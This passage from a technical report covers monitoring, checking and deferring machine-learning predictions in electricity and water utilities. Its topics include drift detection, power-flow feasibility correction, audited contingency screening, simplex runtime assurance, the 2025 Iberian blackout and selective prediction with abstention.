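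*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to ignore harmless changes in the inputs. The method learns which features of the inputs affect a system's stability and tests whether the new inputs make instability too likely. In tests on simulated systems and a 39-bus power-grid benchmark, it balanced false alarms against missed dangers, while each of the other methods failed in at least one setting. It still assumes that the learned connection between inputs and stability holds, at least approximately, under the new conditions.

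Concept shift causes the opposite problem. When only P(y|x) changes, a detector that receives only x will raise alarms at its usual false-alarm rate, however inaccurate the model becomes. Detecting such a change requires outcomes. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of energy management in small local grids, describes the same division, with distances used to detect changed inputs and forecast errors used to detect a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

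The French lockdown shows how quickly an error check might work. The original model's earlier average error of 1.39% implies a standard deviation of about 1.7%, if the errors were normally distributed around zero. A CUSUM chart with the settings used above, scaled to this spread, would then detect an average overestimate of 4.8%, close to the model's error in the first month of lockdown, in about three days. Checking errors separately by hour and weather would also help with rooftop solar, because a daily average could hide the midday errors it causes.

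Prinster and colleagues run an input monitor alongside an outcome monitor. The outcome monitor adjusts for mild changes in the inputs, so it raises an alarm mainly when the model is no longer reliable.

| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The inputs have changed, but the model still works |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |
| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs have changed too much, possibly with concept shift |
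| No alarm | No alarm | No change found, or too few outcomes so far |

Outcome checks can miss changes too. Vaquet and colleagues trained models to forecast water pressure and monitored the forecast errors for signs of leaks. For small leaks, this worked little better than guessing. The models relied heavily on the latest reading, so once a leak had lowered the pressure, the next forecast was also low and therefore accurate. The week-by-week comparison of pressures did detect these leaks.

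Feedback shift can also distort a model's measured accuracy. If a water company lowers the pressure where its model predicts bursts, it may prevent some of them, and the outcome monitor might wrongly show that the model is getting worse. The company would need to record those districts and judge their predictions separately.

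## Checking a model's output against a physical calculation

An outcome monitor detects a bad prediction only after the operator has used it. For some kinds of output, engineers can find the error before then by calculating what would happen if the operator followed the model's advice.

### Which outputs an operator can check in advance

Suppose a surrogate produces a plan in which A sends 75 MW to C in the triangle of substations. A power flow calculation shows that the intact network can carry this, but a second calculation without the direct line between A and C shows an overload. The operator can reject the plan before any generator changes its output. Engineers can check a plan to switch a line out of service in the same way.

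No physical calculation can confirm a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, which depends on what millions of customers will do. An engineer can rule out absurd values, such as demand above the total capacity of customers' connections, but 9,000 MW and 9,400 MW are both physically possible. The forecast's uncertainty also affects outputs that engineers can check. Generator settings for tomorrow that pass the check at 9,000 MW may overload a line at 9,400 MW, so it makes sense to repeat the check at both ends of the forecast's prediction interval.

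A check saves time only if it is quicker than solving the problem conventionally. A power flow is quicker than an OPF because it doesn't have to search for the generator settings. However, it establishes only whether the settings are feasible, and feasible settings may still be needlessly expensive. Dai and colleagues recommend pairing learned solvers with such checks, which can trigger a correction or a fallback.

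### Correcting infeasible generator settings

Afrin and Ardakanian looked for a common weakness in DeepOPF, PINN and FSNet, the three OPF methods whose feasibility they had tested under stress. None of the three uses the violations found by a power flow to revise its proposed settings. The researchers added a correction step that works with any surrogate whose output includes generator power and voltage settings. For each proposal, a program does the following:

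1. It moves any setting that is outside its own permitted range to the nearest limit.
2. It runs a power flow with those settings.
3. If the result breaks no limit, it accepts the settings.
4. Otherwise, it combines the violations into a single score and calculates how the score would change with each setting.
5. It adjusts the settings and returns to step 1, up to a maximum of 40 power flows.

The score is

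ψ = √(Σ max(0, rᵢ)²),

where rᵢ is the amount by which a voltage, line current or generator output exceeds its limit. The adjustment to the settings u is

Δu = −ψ ∇ψ / ‖∇ψ‖²,

where ∇ψ lists how quickly the score changes with each setting. The program first rescales the settings, since some are in megawatts and others are voltages. This is the shortest adjustment that would bring the score to zero if the score changed in a straight line. Step 4 needs no extra power flow, because the program can work out the rates of change from the one it has just solved.

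In the triangle, suppose demand at C is 130 MW and a surrogate's solution has A supplying 120 MW and the generator at C supplying the rest. The direct line would then carry 80 MW, which is 10 MW over its limit. Each megawatt cut from A's output lowers the line's loading by two-thirds of a megawatt, so the program cuts A's output by 10 / (2/3) = 15 MW, to 105 MW. This brings the direct line down to its 70 MW limit. One adjustment is enough because the triangle's flows are proportional to A's output. The full AC equations are nonlinear, so the program may need several adjustments when it uses them.

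Afrin and Ardakanian tested the correction on the 14-bus network with the same 1,000 cases for each condition. The table gives the share of feasible settings.

| Test condition | DeepOPF, before | PINN, before | FSNet, before | All three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Extreme weather | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Light load | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 100.0% |
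| Demand moved to other areas | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 21.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The average gains are 54.0, 78.6 and 1.2 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 79.9 for PINN and 0.1 for FSNet, which do not match its table.) The result is consistent with ML-OPF-Bench, in which Liu and colleagues found that only methods using the current limits in their calculations kept violations low under heavy load.

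The average time per case, including the power flow calculation that confirms the answer, rose from 33 to 70 milliseconds for DeepOPF and from 29 to 68 for PINN, but stayed at about 64 for FSNet. A conventional solver took 220 milliseconds. These averages include cases that needed no correction. If they cover all five conditions equally, the DeepOPF proposals that needed correcting took about 100 milliseconds each, less than half the solver's time.

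The correction does not account for cost, yet the corrected settings from DeepOPF and PINN were 4 to 6% cheaper on average than the conventional solver's. AC-OPF can have several local solutions, each cheaper than any nearby settings, and a solver may stop at an expensive one. When the researchers ran the solver from five starting points and kept the cheapest solution, the corrected settings from the three methods cost 1 to 10% more than that solution.

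A perfect score on one 14-bus network is limited evidence for a grid with thousands of buses. Afrin and Ardakanian don't guarantee that the correction finds feasible settings within 40 power flows, and it stops if a power flow has no solution. They recommend studying a fallback for such cases. The correction also checks feasibility only for the intact network, so in the triangle it would accept 105 MW from A, although N-1 security allows only 70 MW.

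Checking every contingency at every step would take much longer. Manoharan, an engineer at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States, reports that each power flow takes about 12 milliseconds on a 300-bus network with 268 contingencies. Checking all 268 once would take about three seconds, and doing so 40 times would take about two minutes.

### Auditing a contingency screen

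Control room engineers reduce this work with a fast linear screen that estimates how the flow on a lost line would divide among the remaining lines. They skip the full power flow calculation for outages that look safe, but it is difficult to decide how safe an outage has to look.

An engineer could set the cut-off from past records, choosing the highest danger score at which no more than 15% of the skipped outages would have overloaded a line. Manoharan tested this fixed cut-off on networks with 118, 300 and 1,354 buses under increasingly heavy load. It stayed within the 15% limit on the 300-bus network, but on the other two, 50 to 86% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload.

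An adaptive threshold, adjusted by adaptive conformal inference as results arrived, did better but still exceeded the budget on the same two networks. On PEGASE, the largest, it could not bring the rate below about 50%. Among a group of stressed cases that would all have caused overloads, 97% had scores that predicted none. Moving the threshold can't help when dangerous outages have the same low scores as harmless ones.

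Audited Selective Verification, Manoharan's alternative, uses the scores to save work but relies on full power flows for its guarantee. It has five steps at each operating point:

1. The linear screen scores every credible outage.
2. A program picks some outages at random, regardless of their scores, and runs a full AC power flow for each. This is the audit.
3. Starting with a strict threshold, the program uses the audited outages below it to calculate an upper confidence bound on the violation rate of all outages below it. If the bound is within the budget, the program accepts the threshold and tries a looser one. It stops at the first threshold that fails.
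4. It runs a full power flow for every outage above the last accepted threshold.
5. It skips the outages below that threshold, except those it has already audited.

### How many audited cases are enough

Suppose the audit finds no violation among n outages below a threshold. If more than 15% of all the outages below it were dangerous, the chance of such a clean result would be less than 0.85ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the utility needs

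0.85ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.85 ≈ 18.4.

It therefore needs 19 audited cases. If one of them is a violation, the number rises to 30.

In the same calculation for storms, each hour provided less evidence because failures cluster. The audit avoids this problem by drawing outages at random from a complete list. Every outage on the list has the same chance of selection, even if all the dangerous lines are in one valley.

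Manoharan's experiments use 90% confidence, for which 15 clean cases are enough. They also compare eight audit sizes and keep the one that needs the fewest power flows. Trying eight sizes gives eight chances to pass by luck, so each has to pass a stricter test, which raises the minimum to 27 clean cases.

This invented example combines the steps for a grid with 400 credible outages. The utility chooses three thresholds, then audits 80 of the outages with a 15% budget and 95% confidence. Each row includes the outages in the rows above it.

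| Estimated worst line loading after the outage | Audited | Violations found | Upper bound on violation rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 30 | 0 | 9.5% | Accept |
| Below 80% | 50 | 1 | 9.1% | Accept |
| Below 95% | 65 | 6 | 17.4% | Stop |

The program selects the 80% threshold. Suppose 250 of the 400 outages fall below it and 150 fall above. The program has already solved power flows for 80 outages during the audit, 50 below the threshold and 30 above. It now solves the remaining 120 above the threshold and skips the remaining 200 below, for a total of 200 power flows instead of 400.

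With 95% confidence, at most 15% of the 250 outages are dangerous. Nearly all of those could be among the 200 that nobody checked, so the limit for that group is slightly looser:

15% / (1 − 50/250) = 18.75%.

The first threshold has to include at least 19 audited outages. With fewer, the test fails even if the audit finds no errors, and every outage then needs a full power flow calculation.

### What the audit saves, and why feedback shift does not invalidate it

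At a single operating point, with a 15% budget and 90% confidence, the method avoided between 29 and 75% of the full power flow calculations.

| Network | Credible outages | Share needing a full power flow | Violation rate among skipped outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118-bus | 173 | 71% | 1.2% |
| 300-bus | 268 | 25% | 0.5% |
| PEGASE, 1,354-bus | 1,749 | 47% or 23% | 0.3% |

The paper gives both figures for PEGASE, but only 47% fits its overall range of savings. On the 300-bus network, the time for a full sweep fell from about 3 seconds to 0.8 seconds. A stricter budget needs a larger audit. With a budget of 5%, the 118-bus network had too few outages for the method to certify any threshold, so the method checked every outage.

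A threshold based on past records fails under feedback shift because a new controller can move the grid to operating points that the old operators never used. The audit avoids this problem because it needs no past records and samples outages at the operating point the controller has just proposed. If the scores become misleading, the audit finds more violations and the program checks more outages, which takes more computing time but preserves the guarantee.

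Manoharan tested this on a heavily loaded version of the 300-bus network. Replacing the previous dispatch rule with a program that minimised generation cost and ignored contingencies raised the share of dangerous outages from 30 to 61%. With a static threshold based on the old rule, 16.6% of the skipped outages were dangerous. With the audit, 4.3% were, but the method had to check 84% of the outages, so the saving fell to 16%. The new program was a conventional optimiser, and Manoharan leaves testing a learned controller to future work.

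### Whether a violation budget amounts to N-1 security

A rule that tolerates some dangerous outages doesn't provide N-1 security. The measured violation rates were far below the budget but not zero. On the 300-bus network, the method skipped about 200 outages per operating point, so a rate of 0.5% would leave about one dangerous outage unexamined each time. The budget also counts a 1% overload the same as a 100% overload, although the larger one is much more likely to start a cascade.

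Manoharan accepts that the method does not guarantee that each skipped outage is safe. Manoharan presents it as a screen for operators who have agreed on a risk budget, and writes that it should not replace a full check where policy requires one. An operator can list the outages with the worst consequences so that they always get a full power flow. If the operator lowers the budget towards zero, the method checks almost every outage.

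The strength of this reply depends on what the utility does now. If it already checks every credible outage in time, the audit would save computing but somewhat reduce security. If it relies on a linear screen alone, it already skips some dangerous outages without knowing how many. In a test on PEGASE after a change of controller, 33.5% of the outages that an ordinary screen skipped were dangerous, and adding a 10% safety margin made no difference. With the audit, 1.1% of the skipped outages were dangerous.

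The confidence level applies to each operating point separately. With a new operating point every five minutes, there are 288 a day, and 95% confidence allows about 14 of them to exceed the budget. To be 95% confident that none of the day's points exceeds it, the utility can divide the permitted 5% by 288, which raises the smallest clean audit from 19 cases to 54.

### The simplex architecture

A utility can check a model's proposal before use only if a person or program has time to do so. A learned model that continuously adjusts pumps or valves needs a safeguard that works while the model is in control. One such safeguard is the simplex architecture, which engineers developed to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but has no safety guarantee,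 a simple controller designed for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a learned controller runs the pumps that fill a town's water tank, and buys most of its electricity in cheap hours. The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and must never fall below 200. The simple controller turns on every pump. Customers use at most 300 cubic metres an hour, for up to two hours at a time, and the pumps supply 250 an hour once they are running. The monitor has to allow for three losses:

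- The tank can lose 25 cubic metres between checks, which are five minutes apart.
- It can lose 75 more in the 15 minutes the pumps take to start.
- It can lose another 100 during a two-hour peak, because demand exceeds the pumps' output by 50 an hour.

The monitor must therefore switch at 200 + 25 + 75 + 100 = 400 cubic metres. The learned controller can use only the top 600 cubic metres of the tank, although 800 are above the legal minimum. If the pumps supplied 300 cubic metres an hour, it could use another 100. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of this limit in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The complex controller's freedom depends on how large a region engineers can prove safe for the backup. They reduce the problem by choosing among several backups according to the situation, and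 tested this on path tracking for mobile robots.

The same arrangement can work for calculations. In *GURU* (2026), a design for using AI agents in critical engineering, the agents make proposals, a validated solver provides the trusted answer, and a set of rules decides between them. The paper also notes that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants' digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. A second copy of a learned model would likewise be a poor backup because it would have the same faults as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar point about learned components in autonomous vehicles and other machines.

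A utility can rest its safety argument on the monitor and the backup, so it could retrain the learned model without repeating the whole argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying such monitors makes the safety argument depend on the learned model again. Manoharan's static threshold is an example of a safeguard that depended on the system it guarded, since it was valid only for operating points like those the previous dispatch rule had produced.

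### Errors in the physical model

A power flow calculation is itself a model, and engineers often train a surrogate on results from the same solver that later checks it. Suppose the surrogate recommends settings for which the solver predicts 412 kV at a substation, assuming that nearby generators will absorb enough reactive power to lower the voltage by 20 kV. If they absorb only half as much, the true voltage will be about 422 kV. If the limit is 420 kV, the settings are unsafe, but they pass the check because the surrogate and the solver rely on the same wrong assumption.

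An assumption of this kind failed before the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal. The blackout was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excess voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. Spain's operator, Red Eléctrica, had assumed in its usual daily calculations that every generator would follow the voltage-control rules. It concluded in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that the generators subject to those rules had not absorbed the required reactive power. The expert panel also found that some conventional generators had not followed the requirements, and that many generators' protection settings did not match the rules or the system's needs.

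Red Eléctrica (2026) emphasises that all prior analyses had shown the grid meeting its security criteria. It adds that at least nine generation trips were incorrect, far more than the single loss that N-1 security covers. The panel found many interacting causes and did not assign liability. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies paid for, draws attention to the operator's planning. One generator scheduled to support voltage in the south-west became unavailable the night before, and the operator did not replace it.

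None of these accounts identifies a learned model as a cause, but they show that a correct power flow calculation can wrongly indicate that a grid is safe when its assumptions about equipment are wrong. A check on line loadings alone would also have missed the danger. Manoharan's guarantee, for example, covers only thermal overloads, although engineers could extend the audit to voltage limits.

Speed was another problem. EPRI notes that control rooms typically rerun their contingency calculations every five or ten minutes, and that rapid switching can outpace them. Spanish operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 2,500 MW of generation disconnected in about 78 seconds during the final cascade.

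Physical models of the North American grid have had similar errors. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries connect to the grid through power electronics, whose settings determine how they respond to a fault. Since 2016, NERC has analysed major events in which such plants unexpectedly cut their output, by more than 15,000 MW in total. NERC's 2025 alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, reports that planning studies had not predicted these events and that NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. The alert tells plant owners to record every change to their equipment and guard against software updates that reset controls to factory values. Such an update could make a utility's model wrong without any visible change at the plant.

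FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) distinguishes two ways to find these errors. Verification compares a model's structure and settings with the equipment's documents, while validation compares the model's results with measurements. One of the new standards requires planners to validate their system models at least every 24 months, so a change could go unnoticed for a long time between validations.

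Utilities can compare some results with measurements much more often. After a switching action, SCADA measurements show whether the flows and voltages match the power flow calculation used to approve it. If the calculation put 60 MW on the triangle's direct line and accurate meters show 66 MW, some input or line data must be wrong. Engineers can make this comparison every few minutes for the intact network, but they can check the results for the loss of a particular line or generator only when that loss happens.

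## Deciding whether to use, check or reject a prediction

At 4:00 p.m., the operator who sets the evening's reserve may have a demand forecast, its prediction interval, a score for how unusual the inputs are, and a power flow calculation for the resulting generation plan. Some of these may look fine and others worrying. Before reserve orders close at 4:30, the operator has to use the forecast, check it, or reject it and use the fallback.

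### The cost rule

Suppose a check costs c and removes any error, and acting on a wrong prediction costs L. If the probability of an error is p, using the prediction unchecked costs pL on average. The check costs c whether or not it finds anything. Checking is therefore cheaper when

pL > c, or p > c/L.

If a check costs $2,000 and a wrong action costs $100,000, the threshold is 2%.

This generalises a rule that C. Chow studied in 1970. Mozannar and Sontag explain in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that Chow's version sets a constant penalty c for declining to answer and a penalty of 1 for a mistake, so a program should answer only if it is at least 1 − c confident.

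Real checks find only a share d of errors, which raises the threshold to c/(dL), or 2.5% for a check that finds 80%. A check that uses the same frozen temperature feed as the forecast finds none of the errors the feed causes, so it is not worth doing for those errors, however small c is.

When there is no time to check the forecast, the operator can compare the expected cost of using it with the cost of the fallback. The hypothetical utility's fallback adds 500 MW of reserve, which costs $5,000 at $10 per megawatt for the hour. If the extra reserve covers the error, the fallback is cheaper when p is above 5%.

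Both costs can change in a storm. A shortage might then cost $2 million, and a check might cost $10,000 because it takes a forecaster away from other urgent work. The threshold falls to 0.5%.

The probability of error is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose the model's estimate is 1%, but a shift in conditions has raised the true probability to 5%. Because the estimate is below the 2% threshold, the operator uses the prediction unchecked, at an average cost of $5,000, when checking would have cost $2,000. If tests on held-out storms show that the true error rate can be five times the estimate, the utility can divide its threshold for storms by five. It can't work out such a correction for kinds of shift it hasn't tested.

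### Choosing how many predictions to accept

In selective prediction, a program gives each prediction a confidence score and rejects those that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the acceptance rate. If lower-scoring predictions are wrong more often, it also lowers the error rate among the accepted predictions. A plot of that error rate against the acceptance rate shows what share of predictions must be rejected to reach a given accuracy.

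Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a way to choose the threshold with a guarantee. Engineers set a target error rate and a small permitted chance δ of missing it. A program then does the following:

1. It sorts m past predictions with known outcomes by their confidence scores.
2. It tries the score in the middle of the list as a threshold and counts the errors among the predictions it would accept.
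3. From that count it calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, much as in the contingency audit.
4. If the bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold. Otherwise it tries a stricter one.

Each try halves the part of the list still to search, so the program needs about log₂ m tries. Because there are several, each must meet the stricter level δ / log₂ m. With 1,024 past predictions there are ten tries, so for 95% confidence each must meet 0.05 / 10 = 0.005. To guarantee an error rate below 2%, a threshold that accepts no wrong predictions must accept at least 263 predictions, because 0.98²⁶³ is just under 0.005.

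Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their neural network misclassified about 6.5% of all the photographs. The table shows the results at 99.9% confidence.

| Target error rate | Measured error rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |

Manoharan reports a similar trade-off for contingency screening. On the 300-bus network, when the permitted share of dangerous outages among those skipped was cut from 15% to 5%, the share of outages needing a full power-flow calculation rose from 25% to 37%. With a 1% limit, every outage needed one. On the much larger PEGASE network, where each audit can include more outages, 24% of the calculations could still be skipped under the 1% limit.

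Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer a target error rate to a cost rule because costs are often hard to estimate, for example when deciding whether an autopilot should hand over to the driver. But the target applies to the average error rate, which can be low even when some forecasts are risky enough to be worth checking. Suppose a utility accepts 1,000 forecasts, of which 900 have a 0.5% chance of error and 100 have a 5.5% chance. The average is 1%, which meets a 2% target. Using the 100 riskier forecasts unchecked would cost $550,000 on average, while checking them would cost $200,000. A utility with even rough cost estimates can do better by applying the cost rule to each forecast.

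Engineers can also fix the acceptance rate and minimise the error, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes. This suits a utility with few staff to check predictions, but the threshold comes from past data, so the acceptance rate will fall if a storm lowers most confidence scores. The guarantee on the error rate has the same weakness, because it assumes new predictions arise independently and under the same conditions as past ones.

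### Experiments on abstention under shift

Most tests of selective prediction use images or text, and *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that few of them involve distribution shift. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, provide evidence closer to infrastructure. They compared 12 ways of making 95% prediction intervals on seven engineering data sets, including one that records the output of a gas-fired power plant. For the severe test on the power plant data, they trained models on the coolest 75% of hours and tested them on the hottest 25%.

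Only one of the 12 methods, the weighted form of conformal prediction, could abstain. Its interval becomes infinite when too few past errors are relevant, and this counts as an abstention. The table shows five of the data sets.

| Prediction | Abstained, conditions as in training | Abstained, partial shift | Abstained, severe shift | Interval coverage when it answered, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
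| Power plant output | 0% | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Remaining life of a jet engine with a new kind of fault | 0% | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Street air pollution, from a cheap sensor in its first winter | 0% | 0% | 68% | 95% |
| Strength of concrete older than any in training | 1% | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in training | 0% | 54% | 100% | – |

The 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverage of 40 to 75% under severe shift, so abstaining avoided many misleading intervals. But the few intervals that the abstaining method did give were not always safe to use. On the concrete dataset, it gave about eight per run, and a third of them were wrong. The method also needs a batch of inputs from the new conditions to calculate its weights, so a utility would have to supply forecast weather for the coming hours.

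For the power plant, the method may have abstained far more than necessary, because the other methods' typical error was only 1.4 times as large in the hottest hours as in ordinary ones. But nobody could have known from the cooler hours alone that the error would grow so little. The corresponding ratio was 3.6 for concrete, 5.6 for heating needs and 70 for the drag on a yacht's hull at high speed.

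A confidence score can also fail by missing bad forecasts. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wide prediction interval doesn't always mean a large error, and that intervals can be narrow in conditions the model regularly gets wrong. The researchers trained a second model to predict how each forecast's error would rank among past errors, using features of the recent data such as trend and seasonality. On later data from the collections used to train it, its rankings agreed well with the actual errors (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90). The rankings agreed less well on a different collection until the researchers retrained the second model on 30% of the new forecasts. A utility entering its first severe winter with a model would have no forecasts from such conditions to retrain on.

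### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejected prediction. But another person or system then has to make the prediction, and may do it badly. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, which trains the rejection rule on the combined performance of the model and the decision-maker that takes over. It showed that ordinary rejection is the special case in which that decision-maker's performance is the same on every case.

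If the aim is simply to be right as often as possible, Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best rule is to defer when

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x),

where x is the current input. Suppose that on cold holidays the demand model makes a serious error 12% of the time and the similar-day method does so 20% of the time. A 2% rejection threshold would discard the model's forecast in favour of a worse one. Under learning to defer, the utility would keep the model's forecast and could hold extra reserve because both methods are poor.

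Training the model and the deferral rule together can improve results further, because a simple model can concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard. The risk for a utility is that a model that has learned to leave storms to a forecaster will be of little help during a storm when the forecaster has no time.

The method needs records of the expert's past decisions on the same kinds of case, and such records are scarce. Madras and colleagues used partly artificial data because real decisions were hard to obtain. For an automatic fallback, a utility can easily build these records by running the fallback every hour and saving all its forecasts, including unused ones.

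Past performance can also be out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy scans in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. The paper's method adjusts to the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. It was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, using simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time. However, it assumes that the task itself stays the same. In a storm, the forecasters may be tired and the relation between weather and demand may also be changing.

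Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, allow for changing conditions. Their system consults an outside forecaster when

expected squared error of the outside forecast + fee < expected squared error of its own forecast.

The method learns from past records how the errors of different forecasters are correlated, so it can use the result of consulting one to update its estimates for the others. On weather data from Jena, it consulted in every round when there was no fee, in 61% of rounds at a fee of 0.8, and never at a fee of 6.4. The "experts" it consulted were other forecasting models, so the experiment is better evidence for choosing between a learned model and an automatic fallback than for calling in a person.

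### When abstentions cluster in emergencies

The main objection to abstention is that it removes the model when operators most need help. A utility that rejects forecasts in 5% of hours does so for 438 hours a year, which could be concentrated in about 18 whole days. In the power plant results, the abstention rate rose from zero in ordinary hours to 95% in the hottest ones. The contingency audit likewise required checking far more outages after a change of controller on a heavily loaded grid.

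If a forecaster needs 20 minutes to replace one hourly forecast, replacing the forecasts rejected on an average day takes 24 minutes. If a storm causes 24 rejections, the work takes eight hours. If five models for demand, solar output and other quantities each have 24 forecasts rejected that day, it takes 40 hours, and the same staff are also dealing with broken equipment.

Requiring the model to give a prediction in every case would not solve this. An operator who gets a bad forecast without a warning has less work but a worse basis for setting reserve. Lawal and colleagues write, "Abstention transfers the decision rather than resolving the uncertainty." They recommend deciding in advance how to handle each rejected case, such as by using a cautious default value, adding a safety margin, referring it to a person or taking a new measurement.

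A utility should plan its fallback for the day with the most rejected predictions. It can run its models on data from past storms, find the highest number of rejections in one day across all of them, and time how long staff take to deal with that many. If they can't finish before the decisions are due, the utility needs an automatic fallback, more people on call, or both.

When there is time for only some of the checks, the cost rule gives an order of priority. Suppose three predictions arrive together.

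| Prediction | Chance of error | Cost of a wrong action | Average cost if unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening reserve | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Contingency near a hospital | 1% | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Pump schedule | 20% | $10,000 | $2,000 |

An engineer with time for one check should choose the contingency, although its prediction is the least likely to be wrong.

Extra capacity doesn't help if the fallback is inaccurate in a storm. The similar-day method relies on a past day with similar conditions, and there may be none after a record cold front. Running both the model and the fallback on data from past storms would show which does better in such weather. If both do badly, the utility has to prepare for a wider range of demand.

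### Graded use

A utility doesn't have to choose between full reliance and none. It can apply the cost rule to each megawatt of reserve. If the next megawatt costs $10 for the hour and saves $1,000 when demand turns out to need it, the operator should keep adding reserve until the chance of needing the next megawatt falls to

10 / 1,000 = 1%.

If forecast errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 150 MW, a reserve of about 350 MW keeps the chance of a shortage at 1%. If hot weather makes the errors 1.4 times as large, as in the power plant test, the chance of a shortage with that reserve rises to almost 5%. Raising the reserve to about 490 MW brings the chance back to 1% and costs an extra $1,400. That is cheaper than a $2,000 check, and the operator can keep using the forecast.

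A margin for forecast error works only if the utility knows roughly how large the errors have become and whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. During Winter Storm Elliott, most forecasts were too low, so a margin calculated as if the errors averaged zero would have been too small.

Operators can also keep part of a forecast and reject the rest. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting* (2026) compared rejecting a whole multi-step forecast with methods that can keep some of its time steps. More freedom over which steps to keep led to lower errors among the accepted predictions. A utility expecting a cold front in three hours might use the demand forecast until then and reject the later hours. Staff would then have fewer hours to replace than if they had rejected the whole forecast.

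### A decision table

The table below is for the hypothetical utility's evening forecast. It assumes that the utility normally holds 350 MW of reserve and that its fallback adds 500 MW.

| Signal | Use | Check | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Inside every limit and close to the training data | Inside every limit but far from the training data | Outside a limit, or after an event that suspends the envelope |
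| Input quality | All readings pass | A gap the utility has tested | A frozen or disputed reading, or an untested gap |
| 90% interval | Up to ±280 MW | ±280 to ±680 MW | Wider than ±680 MW, or infinite |
| Drift alarm | None | Inputs only | Forecast errors, cause unknown |
| Power flow for the resulting plan | Passes at both ends of the interval | Passes at the forecast but fails at one end | Fails at the forecast |

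The interval limits come from the 2% threshold. If errors are normally distributed, the chance of a shortage reaches 2% when the interval is ±280 MW with the ordinary reserve, or ±680 MW with the extra 500 MW. A failure in the last row means engineers have to change the generation plan, even if the demand forecast is right.

The worst result in any row determines whether the operator uses, checks or rejects the prediction. Averaging the rows would be dangerous, because one fault can make several signals look good. For example, a temperature feed frozen at −5°C keeps the input inside the envelope and the interval narrow. Using the worst result does cause more false alarms. If each of the five rows wrongly flags 2% of ordinary hours for a check, the whole table flags between 2% and 10%, so the utility should measure how often the complete table accepts predictions on past data.

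The next table applies these rules to a working Tuesday in March and to a public holiday during a winter storm.

| Signal | Ordinary hour | Result | Storm hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | 9°C, 7,200 MW | Use | −12°C on a holiday, 9,200 MW | Reject |
| Input quality | All six weather stations report | Use | Five of six report, below freezing | Reject |
| 90% interval | ±250 MW | Use | ±600 MW | Check |
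| Drift alarm | None | Use | Inputs only | Check |
| Power flow for the resulting plan | Passes at 6,950 and 7,450 MW | Use | Passes at 9,200 MW, overloads a line at 9,800 MW | Check |

In an ordinary hour, the operator uses the forecast without checking it. The chance of a shortage is about 1%, so skipping the check costs about $1,000 on average, while the check itself costs about $2,000.

The operator rejects the forecast for the storm hour. The interval alone would have justified only a check, but it is based on past errors in milder weather. The fallback, which uses an independent temperature source, gives 9,600 MW. With 850 MW of reserve, the utility can meet demand of up to 10,450 MW. Engineers rerun the power flow at both figures and move some generation to the other side of the overloaded line.

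No past holiday was this cold, so the fallback is also untested in these conditions. The operator can still compare it with the rejected forecast, and a large gap between them would be a reason to order more reserve. The utility also had more than half an hour to prepare, because it could tell from the previous day's weather forecast of −12°C that the envelope would exclude the coldest hours. It could have called in a second forecaster and ordered reserve before its neighbours needed the same generators.

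## How operators respond to model advice and warnings

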